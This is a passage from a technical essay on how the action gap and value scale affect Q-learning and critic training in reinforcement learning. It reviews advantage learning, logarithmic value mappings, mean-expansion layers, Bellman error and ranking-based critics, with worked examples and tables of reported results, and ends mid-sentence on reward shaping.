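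Munchausen-DQN differed from DQN in more than the log-policy term. It also had the bonus for randomness and a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Vieillard and colleagues replaced RMSProp with Adam, acknowledged that this mattered and tested its effect separately. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that DQN with Adam and a squared-error loss performs about as well as distributional agents, so some of the lead over C51 may come from the optimiser. The comparison with IQN is cleaner because Vieillard and colleagues kept IQN's existing settings.

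### When the greedy action is wrong

When a wrong action has the highest estimated value, advantage learning penalises the best action and slows its recovery. Zhang and colleagues include this effect in a bound on the loss. At each update, they measure how far the best action's estimate falls below the highest estimate in each state, and take the largest shortfall across all states. Advantage learning adds α times a discounted sum of these largest shortfalls to the bound.

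A higher bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is higher. The analysis also leaves out estimation errors, so it includes the harm from the penalty but not the benefit of averaging.

Their clipped rule applies the penalty only to actions whose values are already close to the highest. It requires

(Q(s,a) − Q_l) / (V(s) − Q_l) ≥ c

where Q_l is a lower bound on the values and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. Any other action gets the ordinary Bellman update. Consider the earlier state with two actions worth 1 and 0.9, whose estimates start at 0 and 5. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 needed 18 updates to rank them correctly. With Q_l = 0 and c = 0.8, the best action's ratio is 0/5, so it escapes the penalty and the first update corrects the ranking.

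For the three actions worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0, these settings lead to values of 10, 8 and 7. The rule widens the narrow gap tenfold and leaves the third action at its true value. With c = 0.9, the second action's value would never settle, though the ranking would stay correct throughout. The value would fall from 9.8 to about 8.96 over six updates, drop below the threshold, return to 9.8 and start again.

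Zhang and colleagues illustrated the delay on a chain of 11 states. The agent earns 1 in the right half, loses 1 in most of the left half and earns 3 at the far left end, so moving left is best everywhere. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. They used a perfect model and exact updates, with γ and α both 0.99 and c = 0.9.

| Rule | Iterations until the policy is optimal | Average gap after 500 iterations |
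|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman | 78 | 1.65 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |

After ten iterations, the agent using advantage learning still moved right in seven of the 11 states, because the reward on that side was closer. The experiment had no errors for wider gaps to protect against, so it could show only their drawbacks. It also used a higher α than the 0.9 usual in Atari experiments.

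Tests with neural networks give better evidence about the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on five simplified Atari games from MinAtar and on Pixelcopter, a small helicopter game, with five runs each. Clipped advantage learning beat unclipped advantage learning in every game except Freeway, where the two were nearly equal. The researchers also measured the learned gaps in Seaquest and Space Invaders, and the widest gaps did not produce the best play in either game. The clipped rule scored highest in both, although its gaps were narrower than those of advantage learning and wider than DQN's.

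The clipped rule scored higher than advantage learning in nine of 12 full Atari games. That comparison is weaker because Zhang and colleagues chose c separately for each game and ran only three trials. Plain DQN scored higher than both methods in Seaquest.

*Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) further supports limiting the penalty. It gives conditions under which bounded penalties still lead to convergence, which suggests that Munchausen reinforcement learning converges despite its cap. It also shows that bounding the penalty reduces errors that gap-increasing operators introduce.

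### Gaps of very different sizes

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) argues that uneven gaps do more harm than small ones. It examines why agents with low discount factors learn badly when rewards are rare. A common explanation was that a low discount factor makes the gaps too small.

The experiment used a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. The agent could try to move left or right, only the exits gave rewards, and moving left was best in every state whatever the discount factor. A policy scored 1 if it moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise. The program estimated the values with a linear function, in which each weight covered one, two, three or five neighbouring states, depending on the version. Every version could represent the correct values exactly. The program also updated every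 state and action in turn, so poor exploration could not explain a low score.

With one weight per state, learning worked at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared weights, performance collapsed below a certain discount factor, and this threshold was higher when each weight covered more states. Van Seijen and colleagues then multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as wide, and performance hardly changed. It also hardly changed when they added rewards that raised all values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values.

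The first result is less surprising than it seems because, as van Seijen and colleagues note later in the paper, scaling the values doesn't affect learning in most linear methods, since the errors scale with the gaps. The experiment rules out the absolute size of the gap as the cause, but not its size relative to the errors. The second result is more useful because it shows, in a controlled case, that a large value common to all actions did no harm even though the learner had to estimate it.

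Their own hypothesis concerns how much the gap varies between states. To see why a low discount factor γ matters, suppose that the left exit gives a reward of 1, the right exit gives none and every move succeeds. One step from the left exit, moving left gives the reward at once. Moving right first delays it by two steps, so the gap is 1 − γ². In a state 48 steps further away, the gap is γ⁴⁸ times as large. The two gaps are 0.020 and 0.012 with γ = 0.99, but 0.75 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with γ = 0.5.

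A low discount factor widens the gap near the reward and almost eliminates it far away. If five neighbouring states share one weight at γ = 0.5, the gap changes 16-fold from the first to the last, so an error too small to matter in one state can reverse the ranking of actions in another. Van Seijen and colleagues measure this variation as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the gap, leaving out states where the gap is zero.

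To reduce this variation, their method stores each value on a logarithmic scale:

f(Q) = c ln(Q + γ^k) + d

The logarithm keeps the order of the actions but turns ratios into differences. In the chain with γ = 0.5, moving left is worth four times as much as moving right in every state but the last. With c = 1, the gap on the logarithmic scale is therefore close to ln 4, about 1.39, in nearly every state. The term γ^k avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also makes the gaps shrink again beyond about k steps. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the next state's value back to ordinary units, adds the reward and converts the result to the logarithmic scale.

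Averaging logarithms underestimates the average of random returns. If the return is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its average is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. The algorithm therefore averages random outcomes in ordinary units before taking the logarithm, with a separate step size. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges and report that it performs much better than earlier methods at low discount factors.

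The mapping also changes what the training minimises. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given percentage counts about equally whether the value is large or small, so training gives small values more weight than it would without the mapping. The better performance supports the hypothesis, but we can't tell how much of it comes from even gaps and how much from this change in weighting.

If the hypothesis is correct, plain advantage learning can't help by making the gaps more even, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. For example, if two states have best actions worth 10 and gaps of 0.2 and 3, the wider gap is 15 times the narrower one both before and after advantage learning. The cap in Munchausen-DQN changes the gaps to about 1.1 and 3.9, a ratio of 3.5. The clipped rule with c = 0.8 changes them to 2 and 3, a ratio of 1.5. More even gaps may therefore be one reason the clipped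 rules succeed, though this is an inference from the formulas.

### Learning the shared part separately

Other methods, such as the dueling network, change the network's output but not the target. The dueling network's state-value branch outputs a baseline shared by all actions. This baseline equals the average action value because the network subtracts the average of its raw advantage outputs from each of them.

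Regularised dueling Q-learning, which Daley and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same two branches but doesn't fix the baseline. It penalises the squares of all the outputs, which pushes the network to represent the values with small numbers. These should take less time to reach because a network's outputs start near zero and change gradually.

Nagarajan and colleagues (ICML 2026) achieve a similar effect with a final layer that has no weights. This mean-expansion layer receives one output per action and adds k times their average to each. If the outputs are (3, 1) and k = 2, the average is 2, so the layer adds 4 to each and produces the action values (7, 5). The average rises from 2 to 6, but the gap between the two values stays at 2.

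The methods represent these two action values as follows:

| Method | Baseline | Individual numbers | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | none | 7, 5 | 74 |
| Dueling network | 6 | 1, −1 | 38 |
| Regularised dueling, at its smallest penalty | 4 | 3, 1 | 26 |
| Mean-expansion layer, k = 2 | not stored | 3, 1 | 10 |

The layer speeds up learning of the part the action values share, but it doesn't directly widen the gap between them. Suppose each value has its own entry in a table, the target for the first action is 8 instead of 7, and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning changes the values from (7, 5) to (7.1, 5). With the mean-expansion layer, the outputs change from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1.1), and the action values become (7.5, 5.4). The gap grows by 0.1 in both cases, but the layer also raises both values by a further 0.4.

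A test on a grid of 25 squares showed the same effect. In the first 1,000 steps, the table-based version completed over 20 per cent more episodes than Q-learning for most values of k. The advantage shrank with more training, as both methods mastered the task.

Nagarajan and colleagues then added the layer to DQN, with k equal to the number of actions, and trained it on 57 Atari games with five runs each. The new agent achieved a higher aggregate score than DQN and matched DQN's best in less than 40 per cent of the training time. Adding the layer to IQN also improved its aggregate score. The gain for DQN persisted when they replaced Adam with the older RMSProp optimiser.

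The dueling network did not outperform this modern version of DQN, contrary to the original results. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that its benefits may depend on older training settings, though they say a firm conclusion would need more tuning. Regularised dueling Q-learning scored higher than the mean-expansion layer, but it has an extra branch of weights and a different loss.

Overestimation fell in all 57 games, but scores did not always improve. According to the end-of-training scores that Nagarajan and colleagues report, the agent with the layer did better than DQN in 43 games and worse in 13, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of these differences are tiny, but in Venture the agent with the layer averaged 239, compared with 1,209 for DQN.

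The relative gap, which is the gap divided by the size of the average value, rose in most games. It can rise even if the gap doesn't widen. If the average value falls from 15 to 10 and the gap stays at 0.04, the relative gap rises by half. The layer made the values much smaller, so the rise doesn't establish that the gaps themselves widened. The chain of 50 states also shows that the relative gap can shrink without affecting learning.

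Nagarajan and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Spreading each error over all the actions may keep one action's value from rising far above the rest, which would lower the maximum in the targets. A network that doesn't have to use its capacity to represent a large value common to all the actions may also represent the differences between them better. They say they still lack a mechanistic explanation for either effect.

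### Which comparisons isolate the gap

The mean-expansion results don't show whether the better scores came from wider gaps, faster learning or lower bias, because all three changed together. A different change to the target can also lower bias. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) replaces the maximum with an average that gives more weight to higher values, and proves that this reduces overestimation. If a method both widens the gap and lowers the estimates, either effect may explain its better scores.

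Zhang and colleagues' tests on the six small games come closer, because they include an agent called Soft-DQN. It has the bonus for randomness from Munchausen-DQN but not the log-policy term that widens the gap. These are the average improvements over DQN:

| Agent | Average improvement over DQN |
|---|---|
| Advantage learning | 20% |
| Soft-DQN | 22% |
| Munchausen-DQN | 44% |
| Clipped advantage learning | 46% |

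Soft-DQN has no penalty designed to widen the action gap, yet it gained as much as advantage learning. Adding the log-policy term to Soft-DQN, which produces Munchausen-DQN, doubled the gain. This is good evidence that the term helps, although Munchausen-DQN did worse than Soft-DQN in Asterix. But the term both widens the gap and averages errors, so the comparison doesn't show which effect improved the scores.

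To separate the effects of averaging and wider gaps, an experiment would need to compare advantage learning with an agent that averages the differences between actions using the same weights but doesn't magnify them. If the next-state values stayed fixed, the two agents would always choose the same action. In a full game, a higher score for advantage learning would suggest that wider gaps themselves help, while equal scores would suggest that the averaging explains the improvement. None of the experiments described here includes such an agent.

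## When the size of the values matters

Once an agent has finished learning, it needs only the ordering of the actions in each state. But while it is still learning by bootstrapping, an error shared by all the action values in one state can lead it to choose the wrong action in the state before.

### From one state to the one before

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, one leading to state B and the other to state C, with no immediate reward for either. The best return is 10 from B and 9 from C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the actions are worth 9 and 8.1. Now suppose a network overestimates the value of every action in C by 2. The actions in C are still ranked correctly, so the agent will choose well there. But the target for going to C is now 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 instead of 8.1. Once the network has learned this target, the agent goes to C and loses 0.9 in return.

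An error b(s′) shared by all actions in the next state s′ adds γb(s′) to the value of the action that leads there. The difference between the actions leading to B and C is therefore off by γ[b(B) − b(C)], which is relative error. Here, the choice reverses if C's error exceeds B's by slightly more than 1. Network A's error of 100 does not affect the choice between its three actions, but if it occurred in only one state, an action leading there would be overestimated by 99 with γ = 0.99.

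If the network overvalues both B and C by 2, the targets are 10.8 and 9.9, and the agent rightly prefers B. Equal errors aren't always safe, though. Suppose the agent can either continue to B or stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 9.5. Continuing is worth 9, so it should stop. The error raises the estimate for continuing to 10.8 but leaves stopping at 9.5, because the target for a final step is the reward alone. The agent continues and loses 0.5. (In a game that ends only when the player dies, this bias would favour staying alive, which is usually right anyway.)

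Scale matters too, because the rewards in the targets don't scale with the network's values. Compare an action that earns 1 and leads to a state worth 5 with an action that earns nothing and leads to a state worth 7. With γ = 0.9, the actions are worth 5.5 and 6.3. If the network's values for the next states are a tenth of the true ones, the targets are 1.45 and 0.63, and the agent takes the immediate reward.

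An agent can act greedily if it ranks the actions within each state correctly, but learning by bootstrapping requires correct differences in value between states, in the same units as the rewards. Only the highest value in each state enters the target, so advantage learning can lower a bad action's value from 7 to −20 without corrupting the targets, provided the best action keeps its value of 10.

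Van Hasselt and colleagues similarly note that overestimation in practice differs between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are more valuable. They also cite examples by Thrun and Schwartz in which the policy remains suboptimal however long training continues.

How long the damage lasts depends on where the error comes from. If a table stores a separate value for each action in C, further visits to C will correct those values and, in turn, the value of going there. A neural network may keep overvaluing C if it can't distinguish C from states that are worth more.

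Limited networks also cause a subtler problem, which *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls delusional bias. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a row of four states towards a reward of 2. In the second and third states, stopping always has a value of 0. Moving on has a value of 0.8θ in the second state and −θ in the third, where θ is a shared weight. The agent moves on from the second state only if θ is positive, and from the third only if θ is negative, so no value of θ lets it do both. Yet the target for moving on from the second state uses the highest value in the third, as if the agent could make both choices.

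In this example Q-learning settles on a policy worth 0.3, although the same function could represent one worth 0.5. Unlike maximisation bias, this problem doesn't depend on noisy estimates. When Lu and colleagues removed the updates that relied on incompatible choices, Q-learning found the better policy.

### Softmax exploration

An epsilon-greedy agent needs to know only which action ranks highest. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, instead takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), the same formula as in Munchausen reinforcement learning. A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. These are the probabilities at τ = 1 for four sets of values with the same ordering:

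| | Values | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10.0, 9.8, 7.0 | 53.5% | 43.8% | 2.7% |
| Network A | 110.0, 109.8, 107.0 | 53.5% | 43.8% | 2.7% |
| Network C | 1.00, 0.98, 0.70 | 36.8% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 10, 8, −20 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

A greedy agent would act the same way in all four cases. A softmax agent that used Network C would take the worst action ten times as often as one that used the true values. Error shared by all actions still doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, but they do depend on the size of the differences between action values.

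The temperature therefore has to suit the scale of the values. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that choosing it is not straightforward and that experimenters usually lower it over time. In *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015), the controller rescales its Q-values to between 0 and 100 and starts with a temperature of 100. By the formula, the best action would then be about 2.7 times as likely as the worst, although the paper describes all actions as equally probable at this setting.

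A bonus for future randomness, like the one in Munchausen-DQN, can change the ordering of the values. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) proves that a low enough temperature τ preserves every strict ordering in Q*. The bonus can't exceed τ times the largest possible entropy, a measure of randomness, over the remaining decisions. With ten decisions left and four actions each time, the limit is 10τ ln 4, or about 13.9τ. The bonus therefore can't reverse a gap of 0.9 if τ is below about 0.065.

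### From recorded data to live training

When an agent learns from recorded data before acting in the world, the main danger is that it overvalues actions missing from the data, since it can't test them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by lowering the values of the actions that the agent's policy proposes, relative to the recorded ones. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL could push the values far below the returns of any real policy. The agent then lost some of what it had learned when live training began.

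Suppose one action returns 10 and another returns 2, and the network values them at −20 and −30, which is the correct order. During live training, the agent tries the worse action, and the updates move its value towards 2. Once that value passes −20, the agent prefers the worse action until it has raised the better action's value as well. Live experience corrects one action at a time, so an error shared by both actions becomes a relative error during the correction.

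Values that are too high have the opposite effect. When the agent tries an action, that action's value drops below the others, so the agent tries those next. Researchers use this deliberately to encourage exploration and call it optimism in the face of uncertainty. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this optimism from DQN's overestimation, which arises after the updates and so gives the agent unwarranted confidence in actions it has already learned about.

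Nakamoto and colleagues observed the loss of skill in a simulated task where a robot had to pick up and place an object. CQL's success rate fell when live training began, then recovered as the average Q-value rose to the true range. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops lowering a value once it reaches the expected return of a reference policy. They used the policy that collected the data, because its return can be estimated from the recorded data without bootstrapping. If that policy's expected return is 6 in the example, the better action keeps a value of about 6 or more, so the worse one can't overtake it by rising to 2. This works even when the values are inaccurate, as long as they are high enough.

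Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed the best earlier methods on nine of 11 tasks, but these comparisons may not be reliable. *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) reports that rerunning the released code did not reproduce the published results for CQL and Cal-QL, and that results varied widely between runs. Some of the weaker methods also did far better than the original paper reported. One of them, originally reported at close to zero success on a maze task, reached nearly 100 per cent.

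### Low Bellman error, wrong values

If the size of the values matters, researchers need a way to check it. The easiest quantity to compute is the Bellman error, the difference between a learned value and the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why it is a poor guide. Write Δ for the error in a value. Then

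Bellman error(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ E[Δ(s′,a′)]

so errors of the same sign partly cancel. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every correct value produces a Bellman error of only 0.01. Adding or subtracting 1 at random produces an average Bellman error of 1, although the values are just as far from the truth. Conversely, if the average Bellman error is 1, the average error in the values can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

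The stopping example has the same flaw. The estimate for continuing is 10.8, which is 0.9 times the estimated value of 12 in B, so the Bellman error is zero at the step where the agent chooses wrongly. A non-zero error must appear at some later step if the data cover everything that follows, but otherwise there may be none. For example, suppose a dataset contains a single step from one state to another, and all rewards are zero. With γ = 0.99, values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation, though both should be 0.

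Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the value of a fixed policy in five simulated control tasks. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly and can change the values on both sides of the equation. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the next value fixed while it trains the current one, much as DQN does with its target network. These are the results on the noisiest data, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

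| Task | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Fitted Q-evaluation had far larger Bellman errors in every task, yet its values were more accurate. The Bellman error did correlate strongly with the value error when the data came from the policy being evaluated and the comparison was within one algorithm.

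The experiment measured the accuracy of the values rather than the ordering of the actions, so Network A would have scored very badly on it even while choosing the correct action every time.

### Scoring a value function by what it separates

Applying any increasing function to Q* leaves the greedy actions unchanged but generally produces a non-zero Bellman error. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) argue that a good measure should give Q* and the transformed function the same score. They wanted to predict from recorded data which of several trained robots would perform best, without running them all.

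The off-policy classification score (OPC) is for tasks that end in either success or failure. If an episode succeeded, none of its actions can have made success impossible. A failed episode gives no such information about individual actions, because the mistake could have come at any step, or the failure may have been bad luck. OPC therefore takes the share of steps in successful episodes that have Q-values above a threshold and subtracts the corresponding share of all steps. Each network gets the threshold that gives it the highest score. A second version, SoftOPC, is the average Q-value over steps in successful episodes minus the average over all steps.

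Irpan and colleagues give a bound that links classification to performance. If an agent makes a fatal mistake with average probability ε per step, and a good action leads to failure by chance with probability at most c, the success rate over T steps is at least 1 − T(ε + c). With 20 steps, a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake per step and no chance failures, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time.

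The main test used 15 models for a robot arm that grasps objects, with real success rates between 17 and 91 per cent. The score for each model came from 4,000 recorded grasps. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the performance of the policies, along with results for Pong and for simulated grasping of new objects:

| Measure | Pong | Simulated grasping | Real grasping |
|---|---|---|---|
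| OPC | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| SoftOPC | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Sum of advantages | −0.32 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Temporal-difference error | −0.18 | −0.51 | 0.48 |

The temporal-difference error, which is the Bellman error computed from single recorded steps, correlated positively with performance on some tasks and negatively on others. OPC and SoftOPC were more consistent, although 15 models is a small sample. Both scores also became much less informative in a toy game with highly random outcomes.

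Neither score tests the ordering of actions within a state. A network could give every action in a state the same value, high when the gripper is close to an object and low otherwise. It could score well, because successful episodes contain more of those states, but it couldn't choose an action. Adding a large number to every action's value in a state, with a different number for each state, would ruin the score without changing the policy. SoftOPC also grows tenfold if all the values do. Irpan and colleagues suspect that it performed well partly because the networks they compared had values of similar size.

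So the scores probably predict success partly because they reflect differences between states. A network that has learned those differences correctly has probably also learned which actions lead to the better states.

### Training a critic to rank

In robotics, a separate policy often proposes the actions, and a learned value function, called a critic, scores them. RankQ trains the critic's ordering directly. It keeps the usual squared-error loss on bootstrapped targets, called the temporal-difference loss, and adds a loss for pairs of actions in the same state. If a⁺ should rank above a⁻, the loss is

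ln(1 + exp(Q(s,a⁻) − Q(s,a⁺)))

The ranking loss is 0.13 if the better action's value is higher by 2, 0.69 if the two values are equal, and 2.13 if the better action's value is lower by 2. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the ranking loss, so it does nothing to control error that the values share. Only the temporal-difference loss ties the values to actual rewards.

Choi and Xu create the pairs automatically. In successful episodes, the recorded action should rank above the same action with random noise added, a version with twice the noise, a random action, and an action recorded in an unrelated state. The version with less noise should rank above the noisier one, which should rank above the random action. In failed episodes, the recorded action only has to rank above a random one.

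They compared RankQ with other ways of moving from recorded data to live training. In two of the simulated tasks, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze. In three others, a pretrained robot policy had only 200 recorded episodes and 800 live ones to improve with. The table shows average success rates over three runs:

| Task | Pretrained policy | CQL | Cal-QL | RankQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
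| Large maze, goal-directed data | none | 82.8% | 67.7% | 91.2% |
| Large maze, mixed data | none | 21.0% | 74.0% | 84.7% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 73.5% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 93.0% |
| Stack cubes | 24.0% | 26.0% | 29.7% | 94.0% |
| Put a spoon in a bowl | 20.5% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 80.0% |

RankQ's lead was largest when most of the recorded episodes were failures. CQL and Cal-QL favour recorded actions over new ones even when the recorded actions failed, so they get less useful information from such data. On the smaller mazes and on three tasks with a robotic hand, RankQ was competitive with the best methods but didn't consistently beat them.

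The results on a real robot were closer. Each policy made 72 attempts to stack cubes after training in simulation on a larger dataset. The pretrained policy succeeded in 43.1 per cent of them, Cal-QL in 84.7 per cent and RankQ in 88.9 per cent, which is three more successful attempts than Cal-QL. The RankQ figure comes from a policy saved 40 per cent of the way through live training. The fully trained version succeeded as often as Cal-QL. It had learned to drop the cube from a height to save time, which worked in the simulator but made real cubes bounce.

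The ranking loss contributed something that the temporal-difference loss did not. When Choi and Xu removed it at the start of live training, success in both large mazes fell to zero. In the cube-stacking task with little data, two modified versions of CQL (one with a smoother penalty and one that used successful episodes) stayed close to the pretrained policy's success rate. RankQ therefore supports adding an ordering objective to value learning. It does not show whether ordering alone would be enough, because no experiment removed the temporal-difference loss.

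Choi and Xu also measured how often each critic ranked a successful action above its altered versions. RankQ did best, as expected, since it was trained on exactly these comparisons. CQL and Cal-QL learned similar rankings more slowly. The measurement assumes that actions closer to a successful one are better. This assumption can fail when very different movements work equally well, so a high score does not prove that the critic orders actions by their actual returns.

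### Recognising goals and ranking actions

Contrastive learning trains a critic without rewards. The critic receives a state, an action and a goal, and learns to give higher scores to goals that the agent later reached than to unrelated ones. Training therefore compares goals for a fixed state and action, whereas choosing an action requires comparing actions for a fixed state and goal. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) tested whether critics that are good at the training task are also useful for choosing actions.

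In theory they should be. The ideal score is

f(s,a,g) = ln[ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ] + c

where p(g|s,a) is the discounted probability of reaching goal g after action a, p(g) is its overall probability and c is a constant. For a fixed state and goal, p(g) and c are the same for every action, so they act like shared error and the ranking is correct. This holds for a perfectly trained critic and for the policy that collected the data. A critic trained on limited data has no such guarantee. The same is true of a common variant that uses cosine similarity, which restricts the scores to a fixed range and generally can't represent the ideal score at all.

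On eight simulated robot tasks, the contrastive critics ranked a goal the agent had reached above an unrelated goal 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Singh then tested the critics' choice of actions in a problem with known values, where a point moves in a plane and the value of a move is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The training data contained only moves of length 0.40 or less. Each critic chose from 256 candidate moves, 71 per cent of which were longer than 0.40.

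Singh also tested the critics on PointMaze, a navigation task, with 64 candidates for each state and goal. No exact values exist there, so he used the average of three separately trained value networks as the reference. The hybrid critic in the table had some value training, but it still chose actions by cosine similarity:

| Critic | Average value lost in the plane | Rank correlation in PointMaze |
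|---|---|---|
| Trained on values | 0.078 | 0.90 |
| Contrastive | 0.978 | 0.41 |
| Contrastive, cosine similarity | 0.644 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 0.856 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.570 | |

In the plane, all the critics that selected by a contrastive score did worse on average than random choice. The plain contrastive critic chose a move outside the range of the training data 94 per cent of the time. Its choices also got worse as the number of candidates grew, for the same reason that the maximum over noisy values is too high. If 1 per cent of candidates have wrongly inflated scores, a pool of ten contains at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and a pool of 256 about 92 per cent of the time.

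The rank correlation in PointMaze is Kendall's, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, 0.90 means the critic ordered 95 per cent of pairs correctly, and 0.41 means about 70 per cent. The comparison has two problems that the experiment in the plane avoids. It favours the critic trained on values, because the reference networks learned the same way, and it covers only the 688 of 1,500 cases in which the reference could clearly separate the candidates.

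The critic trained on values also had a more flexible architecture, so Singh tried both kinds of training with both architectures. Training on values raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.70 in the simpler architecture and from 0.46 to 0.90 in the more flexible one. Switching to the more flexible architecture raised it by 0.05 with contrastive training and by 0.20 with value training. Most of the improvement in ordering therefore came from learning graded values with bootstrapped targets. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) notes that a related contrastive objective doesn't determine how the trained critic orders actions, so researchers have to check the ordering by experiment.

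Ordering the actions better did not increase return much. Singh restored the simulator to a given PointMaze state, executed the action each critic had chosen and let the same policy finish every attempt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the critic trained on values gained 0.012 over a random candidate, and the plain contrastive critic gained 0.007. The difference between them was too small to distinguish from zero. Each attempt could last 300 steps, and the critics chose the action for only one step, so later actions could make up for a poor choice. The test doesn't measure how much return an agent would lose by following the worse critic at every step.

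### Testing the ordering directly

A direct test must compare different actions from the same state. An agent normally takes only one of them, so the experimenter needs a simulator that can return to the state and try the others. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports such a test. At each step, a fixed policy proposed four actions. The experimenters executed each one in a copy of the environment, and the critic estimated the value of the resulting state.

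Choosing the action with the best next state raised the success rate to 70.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for a majority vote among the proposals. Yet in 195 pairs of actions with different outcomes, the critic picked the better action only 57 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 53 per cent for the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps between the critic's values and 71 per cent for the quarter with the largest. The critic correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none.

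The figure of 57 per cent understates the critic's accuracy if the measured outcomes are noisy. Suppose one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and the experimenters run each three times. Among pairs whose results differ, the better action has more successes only about 63 per cent of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong in more than a third of them.

Small gaps take far more repetitions to measure. The average learned gap in Seaquest is 0.04. If the return from a given state has a standard deviation of 1, the experimenter would need about 5,000 independent continuations for each action to make that gap twice the standard error of the measured difference. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce the number. Testing only states with wide gaps, where the ordering matters most, can also reduce it, but the experimenter then has to identify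 those states without relying on the critic under test.

The experimenter also has to decide how the agent acts after the first action. Testing the ordering under Q* requires optimal play, which is usually unknown. Continuing with another policy tests the ordering under that policy, which can differ from the ordering under Q*. *ABI* (2026) gives a bound for critics that score short sequences of actions and were trained on one policy but have to rank candidates for another. It bounds the error in any comparison by how much the critic's errors vary between candidates plus how much the effect of changing policies varies between them, since anything all the candidates share cancels out.

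For the same reason, no test within single states can show whether a critic is fit for bootstrapping. A critic could pass such a test with any shared error, including the 2 in state C. To detect that error, the experimenter would have to run the agent from B and C separately and compare the difference in returns with the difference between the two states' highest values.

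## Whether such an agent estimates and maximises reward

The hypothetical Network A from the first section assigns a value of 110 to an action with an expected return of 10, yet it chooses the correct action. Whether 110 is an estimate of reward, and whether an agent that acts on it maximises reward, depends on what we mean by "estimate" and "maximise".

### Four claims

Someone who says that a Q-learning agent estimates and maximises reward may be making any of these claims:

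| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The values are accurate estimates of return | Predicted values alongside the returns that follow |
| Differences between values track differences in return | Returns after different actions from the same state, and returns from different states |
| The behaviour achieves a high return | The rewards the agent collects |
| The agent represents reward as its goal | Behaviour when reward no longer coincides with the things that accompanied it in training |

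DQN's predictions exceeded the returns it obtained in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, which is evidence against the accuracy of its values. High scores show that the agent's behaviour achieves a high return, but they aren't evidence about its values, because a hand-written program with no values could score just as well. There is less evidence about the differences in value between actions, because measuring them requires returning to a state and trying the other actions. The Atari experiments provide little evidence about the agent's goal, because the events that earned points in training also earned points in the tests.

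However, an agent whose values are completely accurate about its own future play must be playing optimally. Bellemare and colleagues note that if Q-values give the exact expected return of their own greedy policy for every action in every state, they must be Q*. A greedy agent will take the highest-valued action at the next step, so the expected return of any action now is the expected reward plus the discounted expected highest value in the next state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and only Q* satisfies it.

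An agent that acts poorly can perfectly predict the returns from the actions it takes. Suppose it correctly values one action at 2, values another at 1 when that action is worth 10, and always takes the first. An experimenter who compares its predictions with the returns it receives will find no error.

### Wrong values that are right for another reward

Designers often give an agent extra rewards to guide it. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In slides on the subject, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

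Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified extra rewards that can't cause this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds

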